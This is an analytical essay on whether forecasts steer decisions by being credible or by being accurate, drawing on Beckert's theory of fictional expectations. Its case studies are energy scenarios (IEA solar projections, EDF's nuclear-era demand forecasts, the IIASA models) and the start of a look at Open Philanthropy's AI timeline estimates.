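# Fictional expectations and AI timelines: do forecasts of AI progress steer decisions by being credible or by being accurate?

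## What fictional expectations are and how the idea can be tested

A fictional expectation is an imagined future that people act on as if it will happen, although nobody can know that it will. The term comes from the sociologist Jens Beckert, who uses it to explain how investors, firms and consumers decide when they cannot calculate what will follow. He calls these expectations fictional because there is no fact for them to match when people act on them, not because they are false. For example, someone may buy shares in an electric car maker because they imagine roads full of electric cars, and they may well turn out to be right.

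Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are a natural place to test the idea. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, so two people who name the same year may expect different things. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how long it will last. A *scenario* is a detailed account of how the future might unfold. It is usually called predictive if its writer means it as the most likely course of events, explorative if it is one possibility worth thinking through, and normative if it is a future to aim for.

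If Beckert is right, forecasts like these can influence investment and policy because they convince people, whether or not they later prove correct. Energy researchers have used his idea to explain why planning scenarios keep shaping policy even when they prove wrong. The more common view is that people listen to forecasters only as long as they get things right.

### The argument step by step

Beckert builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. A company that insures houses against fire faces risk, because enough houses have burned for it to work out a probability. A banker deciding whether to finance the first telegraph lines faced uncertainty, because there were no earlier telegraphs to base a probability on. In *Uncertain Futures* (2019), Beckert and Richard Bronk of the London School of Economics traced this uncertainty largely to two features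 of modern economies. The first is that firms keep inventing things, and each invention weakens the link between past statistics and future results. The second is that everyone's results depend on the reactions of other people, who are also guessing.

People still have to make decisions, and many economists assume they do so rather well. Under the theory of rational expectations, individuals' mistakes about the future are random and cancel out, so the market as a whole forecasts correctly. In *Imagined Futures*, a paper that shares its title with his later book, Beckert (2011) objects that nobody yet has the information needed to forecast real novelty correctly. Some investors respond by holding cash. In his account, those who do invest settle on one imagined future and act as if it were going to happen. He takes the "as if" from literary theory, in which the novelist writes as if the events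 had happened and the reader goes along with it.

Beckert (2024), in *What Makes an Imagined Future Credible?*, concludes that an imagined future must be credible to influence decisions. Truth can't be the criterion, because nobody can check it when the decision is made. *Credibility* is the degree to which decision-makers find an imagined future likely enough to act on. It depends on the audience as much as on the story, so a forecast that a venture capitalist finds credible may strike a finance ministry as absurd.

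A study by Geny Piotti, which Beckert retells, illustrates this. Piotti interviewed managers at German firms that had moved part of their production to China in the mid-2000s. The firms often knew little about what awaited them, and they seem to have been swayed less by calculation than by a general euphoria that the media and chambers of commerce helped spread. Many of the moves lost money, and some managers compared the episode to the Gold Rush. Their accounts fit the theory, but managers who lost money also have a reason to blame the mood of the time rather than their own calculations.

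Beckert sets out the idea most fully in his book *Imagined Futures* (2016). Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, identifies four effects that Beckert attributes there to fictional expectations, which include economic forecasts. Such expectations are coordinating, because people who share a picture of the future can fit their separate plans together. They are performative, because people's actions in response to a forecast change what happens next. They are inventive, because someone imagining a future need not stick to what already exists. They are also political, because they affect where resources go, which leads people to fight over the expectations themselves.

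Economic forecasting illustrates the idea well because its forecasts are so often poor. Outcomes regularly fall outside the ranges given by almost all the prestigious forecasters, yet governments and firms keep spending millions on new forecasts. Beckert and Bronk explain this partly by what forecasters learn from talking to businesses as they prepare their forecasts. A published forecast also gives everyone the same reference point, and it gives a manager evidence of due diligence if a decision later goes badly. Similarly, an official who cites an AI forecast may have made up her mind without it. Sharing a reference point can also lead many people into the same error. Before 2008, the major banks and their regulators relied on the same type of risk model, and when its central assumption failed, nearly all of them were wrong at once.

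### Where credibility comes from

Beckert breaks credibility into parts. A *story-maker* presents an imagined future, and a *story-taker* decides whether to commit resources based on it. Both act in a social setting that makes some stories easier to believe than others.

The story should be coherent, respect known facts and have a plot, and it should leave some details for the listener to fill in. Graphs, tables and formulas are part of it. The speaker's standing, which can come from office or expertise, also matters. Beckert's example of office is Mario Draghi, who as president of the European Central Bank promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Markets calmed down. The same words from a professor would have achieved little, because a professor, unlike Draghi's bank, couldn't buy the bonds. A forecasting institute has no such power, and depends on other people accepting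 that its economists know more than they do.

Speakers can also make a forecast credible by how they act. *Self-binding* means showing belief in one's own forecast by risking money, career or reputation on it, as when a chief executive buys the company's shares. Beckert adds staging, which includes clothes, props and body language, as when Steve Jobs presented a new Apple product in ascetic dress. Self-binding is better evidence of sincerity than staging, but it can't show that a forecast is accurate, because people also stake their careers on mistaken forecasts.

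Story-takers bring emotions, an education and a place in society, and Beckert thinks they actively try out several readings of a situation before one convinces them. Their social setting includes the methods that people accept as respectable, such as a particular family of mathematical models in macroeconomics today or an oracle in some other societies. It also includes memory, such as the some seventy years of monetary crises that led the Argentine public to disbelieve the inflation targets its government announced under President Mauricio Macri. Repetition is part of the setting too, since a story begins to feel obvious when someone hears it from everyone she knows. Yet Beckert notes that professional users of forecasts can become both more confident and more careful after hearing several that conflict.

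He presents the model as a framework for research and leaves large questions open, including whether anyone can predict which story will succeed, why speakers of high standing sometimes fail to convince, and whether it matters if the imagined future is one to hope for or one to avoid. The last question makes the model harder to apply to AI, where many of the best-known forecasts are warnings. The model is a guide to where to look, but it gives no weights to its parts, and a researcher who looks for a source of credibility in a successful forecast will nearly always find one.

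### Facts, coherence and accuracy

Beckert insists that audiences keep comparing economic stories with facts that confirm or undermine them. Readers of a Thomas Mann novel, by contrast, would not abandon it just because its hero is missing from the historical record. This difference is easy to miss if the theory is reduced to the slogan that a future need only be credible. In *The power of expectations* (2019), Beckert gives the example of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder convinced investors with claims she knew to be false. After a journalist exposed the deception, the company's valuation fell from nine billion dollars to zero.

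So accuracy still matters indirectly, because a forecast that keeps missing should lose its influence. But in Convoco's *Interview with Jens Beckert on The Multiple Futures of Capitalism* (2018), Beckert also remarked that it doesn't matter if economic projections are frequently wrong, because forecasters replace them with new ones. Either observation could hold for AI forecasts, and we can find out which does only by examining cases.

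Beckert has said little about AI itself. He wrote in the 2019 article that "the current discussions about artificial intelligence are an example" of decisions people make because of an imagined future. In the earlier Convoco interview, he called AI a good example of a promissory story and recalled the excitement of the 1960s, which later faded. Both passing remarks date from before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when outsiders had far less evidence to check such stories against. The 1960s example suggests that both credibility and accuracy matter, since the story won support on promise alone and then lost it when the results did not come.

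"Coherence" can mean two things here. *Internal coherence* means that the parts of a scenario do not contradict one another. *Shared expectations* means that different people and organisations expect the same future, so that their separate plans fit together. A forecast can have either without the other; millions of people may believe one that contradicts itself. Internal coherence also does not make a forecast more accurate. Beckert told Convoco that Gottlieb Daimler, the car pioneer, expected the German market never to exceed one million vehicles because the country would run out of chauffeurs. His reasoning was coherent, but it assumed that owners would not drive themselves.

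*Accuracy* is how closely a forecast matches what later happens. For probability forecasts, it includes whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. People can check a forecast afterwards even though nobody knew the future when it appeared. In *Imagined futures*, Beckert (2013) therefore overstates his case when he argues that economic forecasts are necessarily wrong, so mocking them for their errors is a categorical mistake. A single-figure forecast of next year's growth will almost never be exactly right, but it can miss by a little or by a lot, and someone who makes many probability forecasts builds up a record that others can score.

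Making a forecast more credible can make it less likely to be accurate. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could come about. Describing a cause and a sequence of events had made the outcome easier to imagine. Detailed scenarios gain credibility in the same way, but each added detail is another thing that could be wrong.

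### Older relatives of the idea

Robert K. Merton, an American sociologist, described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank whose depositors come to believe it is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Beckert gives a larger case from 1997, when investors took a crisis in Thailand as a sign of trouble across Asia. They pulled their money out of countries such as Korea, even though the economies there were in a very different state, and so caused the trouble they feared.

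Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy has to come true by definition. Later sociologists widened the question to *performativity*, a forecast's power to move the outcome it describes either towards the forecast or away from it. Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) traces the history of a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The formula fitted prices on the Chicago exchange poorly at first. Then traders started carrying sheets of prices calculated from it, and market prices moved closer to the formula until the crash of October 1987, when they diverged from it again. (Trading also became cheaper in those years, which would have improved the fit anyway.) Movement away from a forecast is harder to see. Beckert and Bronk mention the scientists who warned about the ozone layer. Governments banned the chemicals responsible, the worst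 did not happen, and people then accused the experts of raising a false alarm.

Beckert keeps some distance from performativity theory. In his view, forecasts matter because they prompt economic activity, which may lead somewhere quite different from what anyone predicted. This is the most distinctive part of his position and the hardest to test, because if he is right, whether a forecast came true does not show whether it had any influence.

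For AI, the most closely related work is the sociology of technological expectations. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip showed in the 1990s how new technologies begin as promises. Once enough people accept a promise, it becomes an agenda with roles for companies, laboratories and funders. Beckert (2021) draws on their work in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination* and adds that even when a promise collapses, money has already moved, institutions have been founded, and people have been trained who would otherwise have done something else.

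### Two firms and a flood wall

A small example shows when belief alone can drive a decision. Two firms must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to invest in a new technology. Investing costs 1. It pays 3 if the other firm also invests, and nothing if it doesn't. A firm that thinks the other will invest with probability *p* expects a net gain of 3*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one third.

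Suppose each firm starts with a belief of 0.2. Its expected result is 3 × 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, so both stay out. Then a forecaster they both trust predicts that the industry is about to take off, and each firm raises its belief to 0.5. The expected result becomes +0.5, so both invest. Each collects 3 for an outlay of 1, and the forecast comes true.

Nothing about the technology changed in between. If the same forecaster had predicted a flop, both firms would have stayed out and that forecast would have come true too, so in this situation we can't tell from a good record whether a forecaster has insight or influence. The firms don't need to be enthusiastic. Each only has to believe that the other will invest, which fits Beckert's remark that a fiction works just as well when people merely believe that others believe it. But both firms' belief has to cross the threshold. A forecast that raises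 it from 0.2 to 0.3 changes nothing, and if a forecast convinces only one firm, that firm loses its 1. The example also assumes that the technology pays 3 when both firms invest. If the technology doesn't work, two convinced firms will both lose their money.

A town deciding whether to build a flood wall is a different case, because the forecast doesn't change the chance of a flood. With the same numbers, the wall costs 1 and saves 3 if the river floods, so it is worth building when the chance of a flood is above one third. If the true chance is 0.2 but a persuasive forecaster convinces the town that it is 0.5, the town builds and is on average 0.4 worse off. If the true chance is 0.5 but the town believes a soothing forecaster who says 0.2, it doesn't build and gives up an expected gain of 0.5. The forecast's credibility still determines what the town does, but whether that decision is wise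 depends only on the forecast's accuracy.

Forecasts of AI progress mix the two kinds of claim. What investors expect of one another strongly affects whether companies will build enough data centres by a given year. Whether the models that run in them can do a scientist's job depends on how well the methods work. More belief can fund more attempts, but it cannot guarantee that they succeed.

### Objections

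If every decision about an open future rests on an imagined version of it, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Beckert answers a version of this worry, that all knowledge becomes "fiction", by distinguishing between situations. Where crucial facts are out of reach, planning is largely a ritual that lets organisations appear to be in control. Where people know more, or where a firm is strong enough to shape the outcome, planning can be rational in the ordinary sense. This is a fair answer, and it implies that accuracy should matter more in some cases than in others.

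A stricter version of the objection still holds. If the only evidence that a forecast was credible is that people acted on it, then "people act on credible forecasts" is true by definition. Researchers can avoid this by assessing credibility separately, either by finding out what the decision-makers believed or by noting the speaker's standing and personal stake before the decision is made. Beckert acknowledges that researchers still have to establish what causal effects imagined futures have, because routines and structural constraints also guide what organisations do.

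The most serious criticism is about power. In *The power of the future*, written for a symposium on the book, Andersson calls its account of forecasting perhaps its weakest argument. She argues that forecasts are often authoritative statements about what will happen, tend to have well-resourced interests behind them, and are seldom just innocent stories about possibilities. She points to the forecasts that played down financial risk before 2008, and to the tobacco companies that deliberately produced ignorance about the future. She also doubts that the future is as open as Beckert claims. In her view, people already know a good deal about climate change, for example, and the question is who controls that knowledge.

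Beckert and Bronk answer the general charge that interests and power explain everything by arguing that people's interests depend on how they imagine the future. For example, forecasts and images of what the Arctic would become shaped what states want there. This argument is persuasive about how interests form over decades, but less so about a single decision, where one can ask whether the interest or the forecast came first. A company that has lobbied against a rule for years did not get its interest from a forecast that appeared last month. Beckert himself concedes part of the point when he describes industry representatives who fight minimum wages by forecasting unemployment.

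Fictional expectations may not be unique to capitalism. Coban, in a 2016 review of the book, observes that someone who gives a gift may expect something in return, much as an investor does, and wonders whether fictional expectations are older than the modern economy. He also suspects that institutions come first and limit what people can imagine. Beckert, in *Imaginierte Zukunft*, the book's German edition, agrees that people imagine futures in every kind of society. Capitalism adds compulsion, because competitors threaten any firm that stands still and a firm that has borrowed must earn more than it spent. The wider reading is the useful one for AI, since charities and governments also act on forecasts. But they don't face the quick losses that a market imposes for errors, so they may believe a wrong story for longer than a shareholder would.

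### Four explanations of a forecast's influence

When a decision follows a forecast, Beckert's explanation has at least three rivals, and each should leave different traces.

If a forecast steers decisions by being *credible*, the decision-makers should have known and believed it before they decided, and their plans should include its dates, its sequence of events and perhaps its vocabulary. Its influence should rise with the speaker's standing, how far the speaker has committed to it, and how well it is presented, even among forecasts with equally good track records. The forecast should also remain influential after some of its predictions prove wrong.

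If accuracy steered decisions, one would expect people to have asked about the forecaster's record, or at least to have known it. They should give more weight to forecasters who have been right, and forecasters should lose influence after a clear miss. If nobody consulted a forecaster's record, the fact that the forecaster was right is not evidence that accuracy steered the decision.

The *interests* of people who use forecasts show mostly in the order of events, because these people wanted the decision before the forecast existed. They choose the forecast that suits them from several and drop it when it stops being convenient, while their opponents cite a different one. In the purest case, the decision would have been the same without any forecast.

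*Visible events* are the easiest rival explanation to overlook, because forecasts and events often occur at about the same time. An accident, a striking new product or sudden job losses may influence people who have never read a forecast. If events are the cause, decisions should cluster after the event rather than after the forecast's publication, official documents should cite the event, and people who read the forecast but did not see the event should carry on as before.

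The traces overlap. An event can make an old forecast believable, in which case both the event and the forecast mattered. The test is then whether people chose the particular remedy that forecast proposed or the one any alarmed person would have chosen. A forecaster may be credible because her record is good, so accuracy can work through credibility. Interests are the hardest to identify, since people rarely write down that they already wanted the conclusion. Their statements and spending before the forecast appeared are usually better evidence than the reasons they gave afterwards.

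## Energy scenarios: solar power, French reactors and German renewables

Power stations and grids take years to build and then run for decades, so governments and utilities have to invest without knowing future demand, and they use scenarios to plan. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, argue that these scenarios are fictional expectations in Beckert's sense. In their view, a scenario must be credible to influence decisions and must give different people "coherent" (shared) expectations, but it doesn't have to be accurate. Expectations are coherent when, for example, a grid operator, a carmaker and a ministry all plan for roughly the same number of electric cars.

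The three work on energy models and wanted to understand what effect their own research has on the outside world. They wrote a narrative review, which arranges theory and earlier case studies into an argument. They did not compare decisions made with a scenario against similar decisions made without one, and they leave that comparison to future research. Their review can therefore show that the theory fits many cases, but not that the scenarios caused the decisions. More detailed accounts of some of the same cases are more cautious.

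### From commission to published scenario

A ministry, company or campaign group usually commissions a scenario from a research institute or consultancy, and the two agree on a storyline, for instance that a country gives up coal and heats its homes with electricity. They turn the storyline into numbers such as fuel prices and future demand, choose a type of model, and decide what to leave out. The institute runs the model and interprets the results in light of the storyline. It then publishes a narrative for the general public, and the assumptions and detailed results for other experts.

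The client affects the content of an energy scenario. Göke and colleagues observe that government scenarios are mostly predictive and stay close to the political consensus, while campaign groups and industry bodies more often publish normative ones. Industry bodies also tend to project higher energy use than environmental groups do.

The calculation usually relies on a planning model. Modellers enter technologies and their costs, the demand to be met, and limits such as a cap on carbon emissions. A computer then searches for the cheapest mix of technologies that meets the demand within those limits. Most of these models are linear, so the total cost is the sum of each technology's output multiplied by its unit cost.

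In a linear model that finds the cheapest energy plan, a small change in a guess about one price can completely change the result. Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity. Coal costs 50 per unit, a new type of reactor costs 49, and the country can build enough reactors to supply at most 80 units. The cheapest plan is 80 units from reactors and 20 from coal, at a total cost of 4,920. If the assumed reactor cost is 51 instead, the cheapest plan is to get all 100 units from coal, which raises the total cost by less than 2%, to 5,000.

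Before publication, outsiders usually comment on the storyline, the assumptions and the early results, and the developers adjust them until they look plausible to everyone involved. One edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, the best-known scenario report, lists more than 100 officials and experts who contributed or reviewed drafts. Outside review catches mistakes, and reviewers who have commented on a scenario are more likely to use it. It also moves the scenario closer to what the reviewers already expected.

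### A decade of solar underestimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based body that advises industrialised governments, publishes the *Outlook*. When it announced *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the agency called the series the world's "most authoritative source" of energy analysis and projections. The series has a poor record on solar power. Göke and colleagues compare the editions from 2009 to 2020 with the solar capacity the world added each year. The agency kept raising its projections, but they were still too low. Meanwhile, the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by 89% in ten years, which most technology experts had not foreseen either.

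The agency says it publishes no long-term forecast, which is a partial defence. Its scenarios rest on assumptions about policy, so if a government introduces a new solar subsidy, a scenario that left it out will be too low even if nobody miscalculated. But an error in the same direction for more than ten years is hard to attribute to bad luck, and any reader who noticed the pattern could have adjusted for it. Göke and colleagues sympathise with the modellers, who had to judge each year whether the latest jump was a blip or a trend. They find the disclaimer less convincing because they think people treat the scenarios as predictions anyway.

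It is much less clear whether the low projections held solar power back. Göke and colleagues make the general claim that such scenarios affect governments and investors, but on solar they say only that higher projections "could have encouraged additional investments". A strong version of their claim is hard to square with solar's rapid growth in the years when the field's most prominent scenarios showed it growing slowly. Many investors must have either ignored the *Outlook* or found subsidies and falling prices more persuasive. The *Outlook* nevertheless kept its readers, as interviews with Swiss utility executives in 2019 show.

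### The French forecast and the campaign for electric heating

In France, the state-owned electricity monopoly, Électricité de France (EDF), forecast demand and had the means to make its forecast come true. Aykut reconstructs the episode in *Reassembling Energy Policy* from archives, documents and interviews. After the Second World War, officials, industry and unions met in a state planning bureau to agree on energy investment. EDF supplied the demand forecasts because nobody else had the data and the models. Bernard Laponche, a physicist who attended the meetings for a trade union, recalled EDF announcing that the country would need a trillion kilowatt hours in 2000. When the chairman asked for at least some explanation, EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, offered to have the computer code delivered by truck.

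The forecasts depended heavily on one number, the elasticity of electricity demand, which is the percentage by which consumption grows when the economy grows by 1%. Experts at the time took it for granted that energy consumption doubled every ten years, or grew by about 7% a year. In an economy growing at 5%, electricity demand would need an elasticity of about 1.4 to grow that fast. If the elasticity were 1, demand would rise by 63% over the decade instead of 100%, and a country that had built for the doubling would have about 23% more capacity than it needed.

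In 1974, after the first oil price shock, the French government decided to speed up its nuclear programme. The finance ministry worried about the investment risk, and EDF defended the programme with forecasts that consistently overstated the elasticity. Demand then grew more slowly than expected and briefly stopped growing. EDF left its models uncorrected and, with the state's backing, launched a campaign urging households to use more electricity, especially for heating, under the slogan "all electric, all nuclear". Puiseux, who ran the company's forecasting division, later recalled that the chairman of the energy commission had privately suggested to him that more vigorous selling could raise the elasticity. Puiseux had thought his figures were constants of nature and was shaken to learn that they were "political action variables".

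Göke and colleagues cite the case as a self-fulfilling forecast. Aykut makes the narrower claim that the campaign restored the old relationship between growth and electricity use only temporarily.

Many histories attribute the reactors to the oil shock instead. Aykut answers that dependence on imported oil was an argument for a large nuclear programme only if electricity demand was going to keep rising fast, and that the forecast made people believe it would. That seems right about the programme's size. But EDF, which made the forecast, also sold the electricity and wanted the reactors. Its interest in building them explains why it defended a number that no longer fitted the data, and its monopoly power explains how it could push demand back up. An independent forecaster with the same number and reputation could not have persuaded French households to install electric radiators.

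### Complicated models and simple assumptions

The French planners accepted figures they could not check, and Göke and colleagues think this is common. They say complex methods make a scenario seem precise and objective even when they don't make it more accurate. Their best evidence is a study of the world's energy future by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. The study ran from 1973 to 1980, cost about $6.5 million, and involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries. One of its widely publicised conclusions implied that the world would have to complete a nuclear power plant every few days for the next 50 years.

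Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to work on its models and ended up investigating them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) describes how he tested whether the models contributed anything. He calculated simple projections, which he called "scenariettes", directly from the modellers' input assumptions, without running the models. These projections were nearly identical to the published results. The institute had described its models as a loop in which information circulated until everything was consistent, but the assumptions had passed through almost unchanged.

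Keepin also made small changes to some inputs, and the results varied widely. The scenarios gave a large role to the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Keepin traced this to a 2% cost advantage that the modellers had assumed would appear 25 years later. Nobody can know relative costs that far ahead to within 2%. As in the example of the two power sources, a tiny difference in an assumed price determined which technology the model selected.

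Keepin published a fuller version as a journal article, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), and a shorter critique in *Nature* with Brian Wynne. Wynne drew the more radical conclusion that energy models of this kind were "symbolic vehicles for gaining authority". Keepin limited his criticism to the scenarios, praised the institute's work in gathering consistent data from every region, and reported that a good number of the scientists involved disagreed with the methods behind the scenarios or the conclusions drawn from them.

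Keepin's findings are strong evidence about where credibility comes from. He pointed out that the project's size added to the authority of its conclusions, although it had little to do with whether they were right. The findings are weaker evidence about influence, because he did not trace any decision to build a reactor back to the study. His critique removed the reason for trusting the projections more than anyone else's guess, but it did not prove them false, since a simple assumption may turn out to be correct. Göke and colleagues add that Keepin could check the models only because he worked at the institute, and they want modellers to publish their code and assumptions so that outsiders can do the same.

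### German targets that did not match

If shared expectations help people to invest, conflicting ones should hold them back. Göke and colleagues illustrate this with Germany around 2021. The government's target was for renewables to supply 65% of the country's electricity use in 2030, but projections showed that existing policies would achieve only about 55%. Other groups called for up to 100%.

They also disagreed about how much electricity Germany would use, which matters as much as the renewable share. As an illustration, 65% of 600 terawatt hours is 390, and 55% of 700 is 385. Two planners could therefore disagree about the share and still expect nearly the same number of wind farms, or agree on the share and expect very different numbers. The uncertainty also affects the case for batteries, electric cars and heat pumps, which depends on how much renewable electricity there will be.

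Göke and colleagues conclude that all this discouraged investment. This is plausible and matches the example of the two firms that each invest only if they expect the other to. But they give no figures for delayed or lost investment, and there is a simpler explanation, which is that policies that deliver 55% are too weak to meet a 65% target. If subsidies are too small or permits too slow, investors will stay away even when they all agree about the future. To separate the effects of policy and expectations, a researcher would need a period in which policy stayed the same while expectations converged, or the reverse.

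### When better forecasts won

Göke and colleagues also report a case that fits their thesis less well. In the 1970s, the established energy models in several European countries projected steep growth in demand, which implied a need for many more nuclear plants. Environmentalists who opposed the plants found that they would not be heard without forecasts of their own, so they built up expertise and developed methods that projected constant demand. Officials eventually included these forecasts in their planning, and the forecasts proved much more accurate than the established ones.

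Aykut describes a similar case in France. Bertrand Château and Bruno Lapillonne developed MEDEE, a model that added up the energy people would need for heating, transport and industry instead of extending past consumption into the future. Officials resisted it at first. But the older models, which tied energy use rigidly to economic growth, could not explain what happened during the oil shocks, and MEDEE's assumptions began to look right. By the 1980s it was part of the official forecasts it had once challenged. Public research funding and data from industrial companies also helped it, so its fit with events was not its only advantage.

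Neither the environmentalists nor the MEDEE team could have won recognition for being right about the 1980s, which had not happened yet. Accuracy mattered in this case mainly because the established forecasters had visibly been wrong about the 1970s, which gave their rivals an opening. The *Outlook*'s solar projections were wrong for longer but kept their audience, perhaps because an unexpected solar boom inconvenienced few of the people who used them, whereas a utility that builds for demand that never comes still has to pay for the plants.

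A rival scenario could also fail for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In 1976 French researchers published ALTER, a normative scenario in which France met all its energy needs from renewable sources. They specified details such as the average size of apartments and the temperature of homes. Many policymakers thought these details were none of the state's business, and opponents warned of an Orwellian government that would interfere in private life. In Germany, by contrast, critics of nuclear power built their scenarios on the official forecasts of economic growth, so their opponents could not dismiss the economic assumptions as wishful thinking. Göke and colleagues cite Aykut's view that this choice was decisive for the German movement's success.

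Their history of renewable energy contains another case in which a failed forecast did harm. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of coal, and writers began to imagine what might replace it. The shortage did not come, and one historian they cite gives this as a reason why renewables won so little support in the following decades. They also warn that countries will miss their climate goals if everyone plans on a technology such as carbon capture and it then fails to arrive. So they think that accuracy matters, but that a scenario can influence people before anyone knows whether it is accurate.

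### What the users do

Few researchers have asked the intended users of energy scenarios what they do with them. For *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo?*, Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer (2023) interviewed 22 people at 20 Swiss electricity utilities in the spring of 2019. The interviewees knew of nine scenario studies on average, but 13 of the 22 had used no more than three. The *World Energy Outlook* was the most popular international study, followed by the scenarios of the oil companies Shell and BP.

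They chose scenarios mainly by publisher. Organisations with a long history of producing scenarios seemed more legitimate to them than newcomers, and hardly anyone checked who had done the modelling. Most thought that scenarios reflected the publisher's interests, but they did not mind. As one said of Shell, "at least I know where they come from and what I get". They considered research institutes the least biased publishers but also the least influential, and used their scenarios less. This seems to fit Beckert's remark about believing what others believe, since an executive who wants to know where the industry is heading may learn more from a biased scenario that is widely read than from a careful one that few people read.

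Many executives, especially at utilities without their own modellers, judged a scenario credible if its results matched what they already expected. Specialists at large utilities wanted the data and assumptions so that they could reproduce the results. Nearly everyone preferred long reports full of numbers, although very few used the numbers. One interviewee distrusted fancy graphs. Braunreiter and colleagues did not record past accuracy among the criteria, which gives some support to the credibility thesis.

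The interviews give much less support to the idea that scenarios steer decisions. Some interviewees could not name a concrete use for them. Five took data from scenarios for their own calculations, two used them to develop strategies or business models, two used them to justify decisions, and one used extreme scenarios to test whether the company's strategy would survive. Most of the time, people read scenarios to keep up with the industry. Braunreiter and colleagues point out that this may still shape what readers think is normal, but that is a much weaker influence than determining an investment. The sample probably overstates the influence of scenarios, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through an industry association's list of people with a known interest in the subject.

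*Contested Futures*, Braunreiter's doctoral thesis (2020), found the same preference for the familiar among other users of scenarios. Fossil fuel companies developed and promoted scenarios that showed the future they wanted. They were also more enthusiastic about carbon capture in public than the employees he interviewed, so those who create a story need not believe it. Researchers spread scenarios further by citing them to show that their own topic matters, or by borrowing figures from them. Göke and colleagues mention related interviews in which researchers avoided citing an environmental organisation's scenario because it would not "look serious", although they had no complaint about its quality.

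### The fight over the agency's scenarios

The American government evidently thinks the IEA's scenarios matter, because it has threatened to leave the agency over them. The conflict was already under way in 2025, and Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026) reports that the criticism centres on the agency's long-term scenarios. The main target is the net-zero scenario, in which the world cuts greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050. *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency* (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026) quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying in Paris on 17 February 2026, "We don't need a net-zero scenario, that's ridiculous, that's never going to happen."

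Two days later Wright gave the agency about a year to abandon its net-zero agenda, according to Reuters' *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda* (2026). European members played down the threat and restated their commitment to cleaner energy. The ministers' meeting ended without a joint communiqué for the first time in nine years, and the chair's summary that replaced it did not list climate change among the agency's priorities. Giordano (2026), in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities*, treats this as an American success. In September Wright nevertheless repeated that the United States would either reform the agency or leave it. He said the agency should stick to its core mission and not produce "scenarios that are more politically popular". The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding, according to Offshore Engineer's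 *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

The agency's net-zero scenario is normative, meaning that it starts from a limit on warming and works backwards to what countries would have to do. Wright's complaint that net zero will never happen would be a good objection if the scenario were a prediction. Either he reads it as a forecast, as Göke and colleagues say users tend to, or he understands it and objects to the goal. The second reading fits better with the administration's wish, which the oil industry shares, that the agency should concentrate on oil, gas and coal. In both cases, his reported objections concern what the agency is for and what it treats as achievable, not its record on solar, where the error was in the direction a defender of fossil fuels would have liked.

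Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the 2026 *Outlook*, published in November, still contains the scenario. The same edition includes a scenario based only on policies already in force. The agency had dropped this second scenario in earlier years but had restored it by the time of the 2025 edition. Its return suits American wishes, though the timing alone does not prove that American pressure caused it.

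By then the war in Iran had cut off the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil. According to Evans, the agency found that many countries were turning to electricity and domestic energy sources to protect themselves, even though its main scenarios had hardly changed since the previous year.

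## A funder that commissioned its own forecasts: Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away money for wealthy donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its main causes is AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from doing serious harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander put its funds at $20 billion and thought this was probably most of the money in the field.

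The Swiss utilities chose among scenarios that outsiders had written, but Open Philanthropy asked its own staff to forecast AI progress, which made it both story-maker and story-taker. The staff published much of their reasoning, so their beliefs are better documented than those of most energy planners. It is harder to tell whether a forecast led them to a decision or supported one they already favoured.

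### A one-in-ten chance

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more and called this figure moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

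His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the existing forecasts to inform the decision. The most useful survey of researchers implied a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). Karnofsky gave this little weight because he thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they had listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked and found none that would clearly take decades of trial and error to develop. Their combined guesses suggested a chance of 10% or more.

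So the estimate rested largely on the opinions of Karnofsky's friends. He admitted this, described these friends as relatively junior, and did not expect to convince outsiders by citing unrecorded conversations. He also explained what would have lowered the number, such as a longer and more varied list of missing abilities. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, so he was not giving 10% to every exciting technology.

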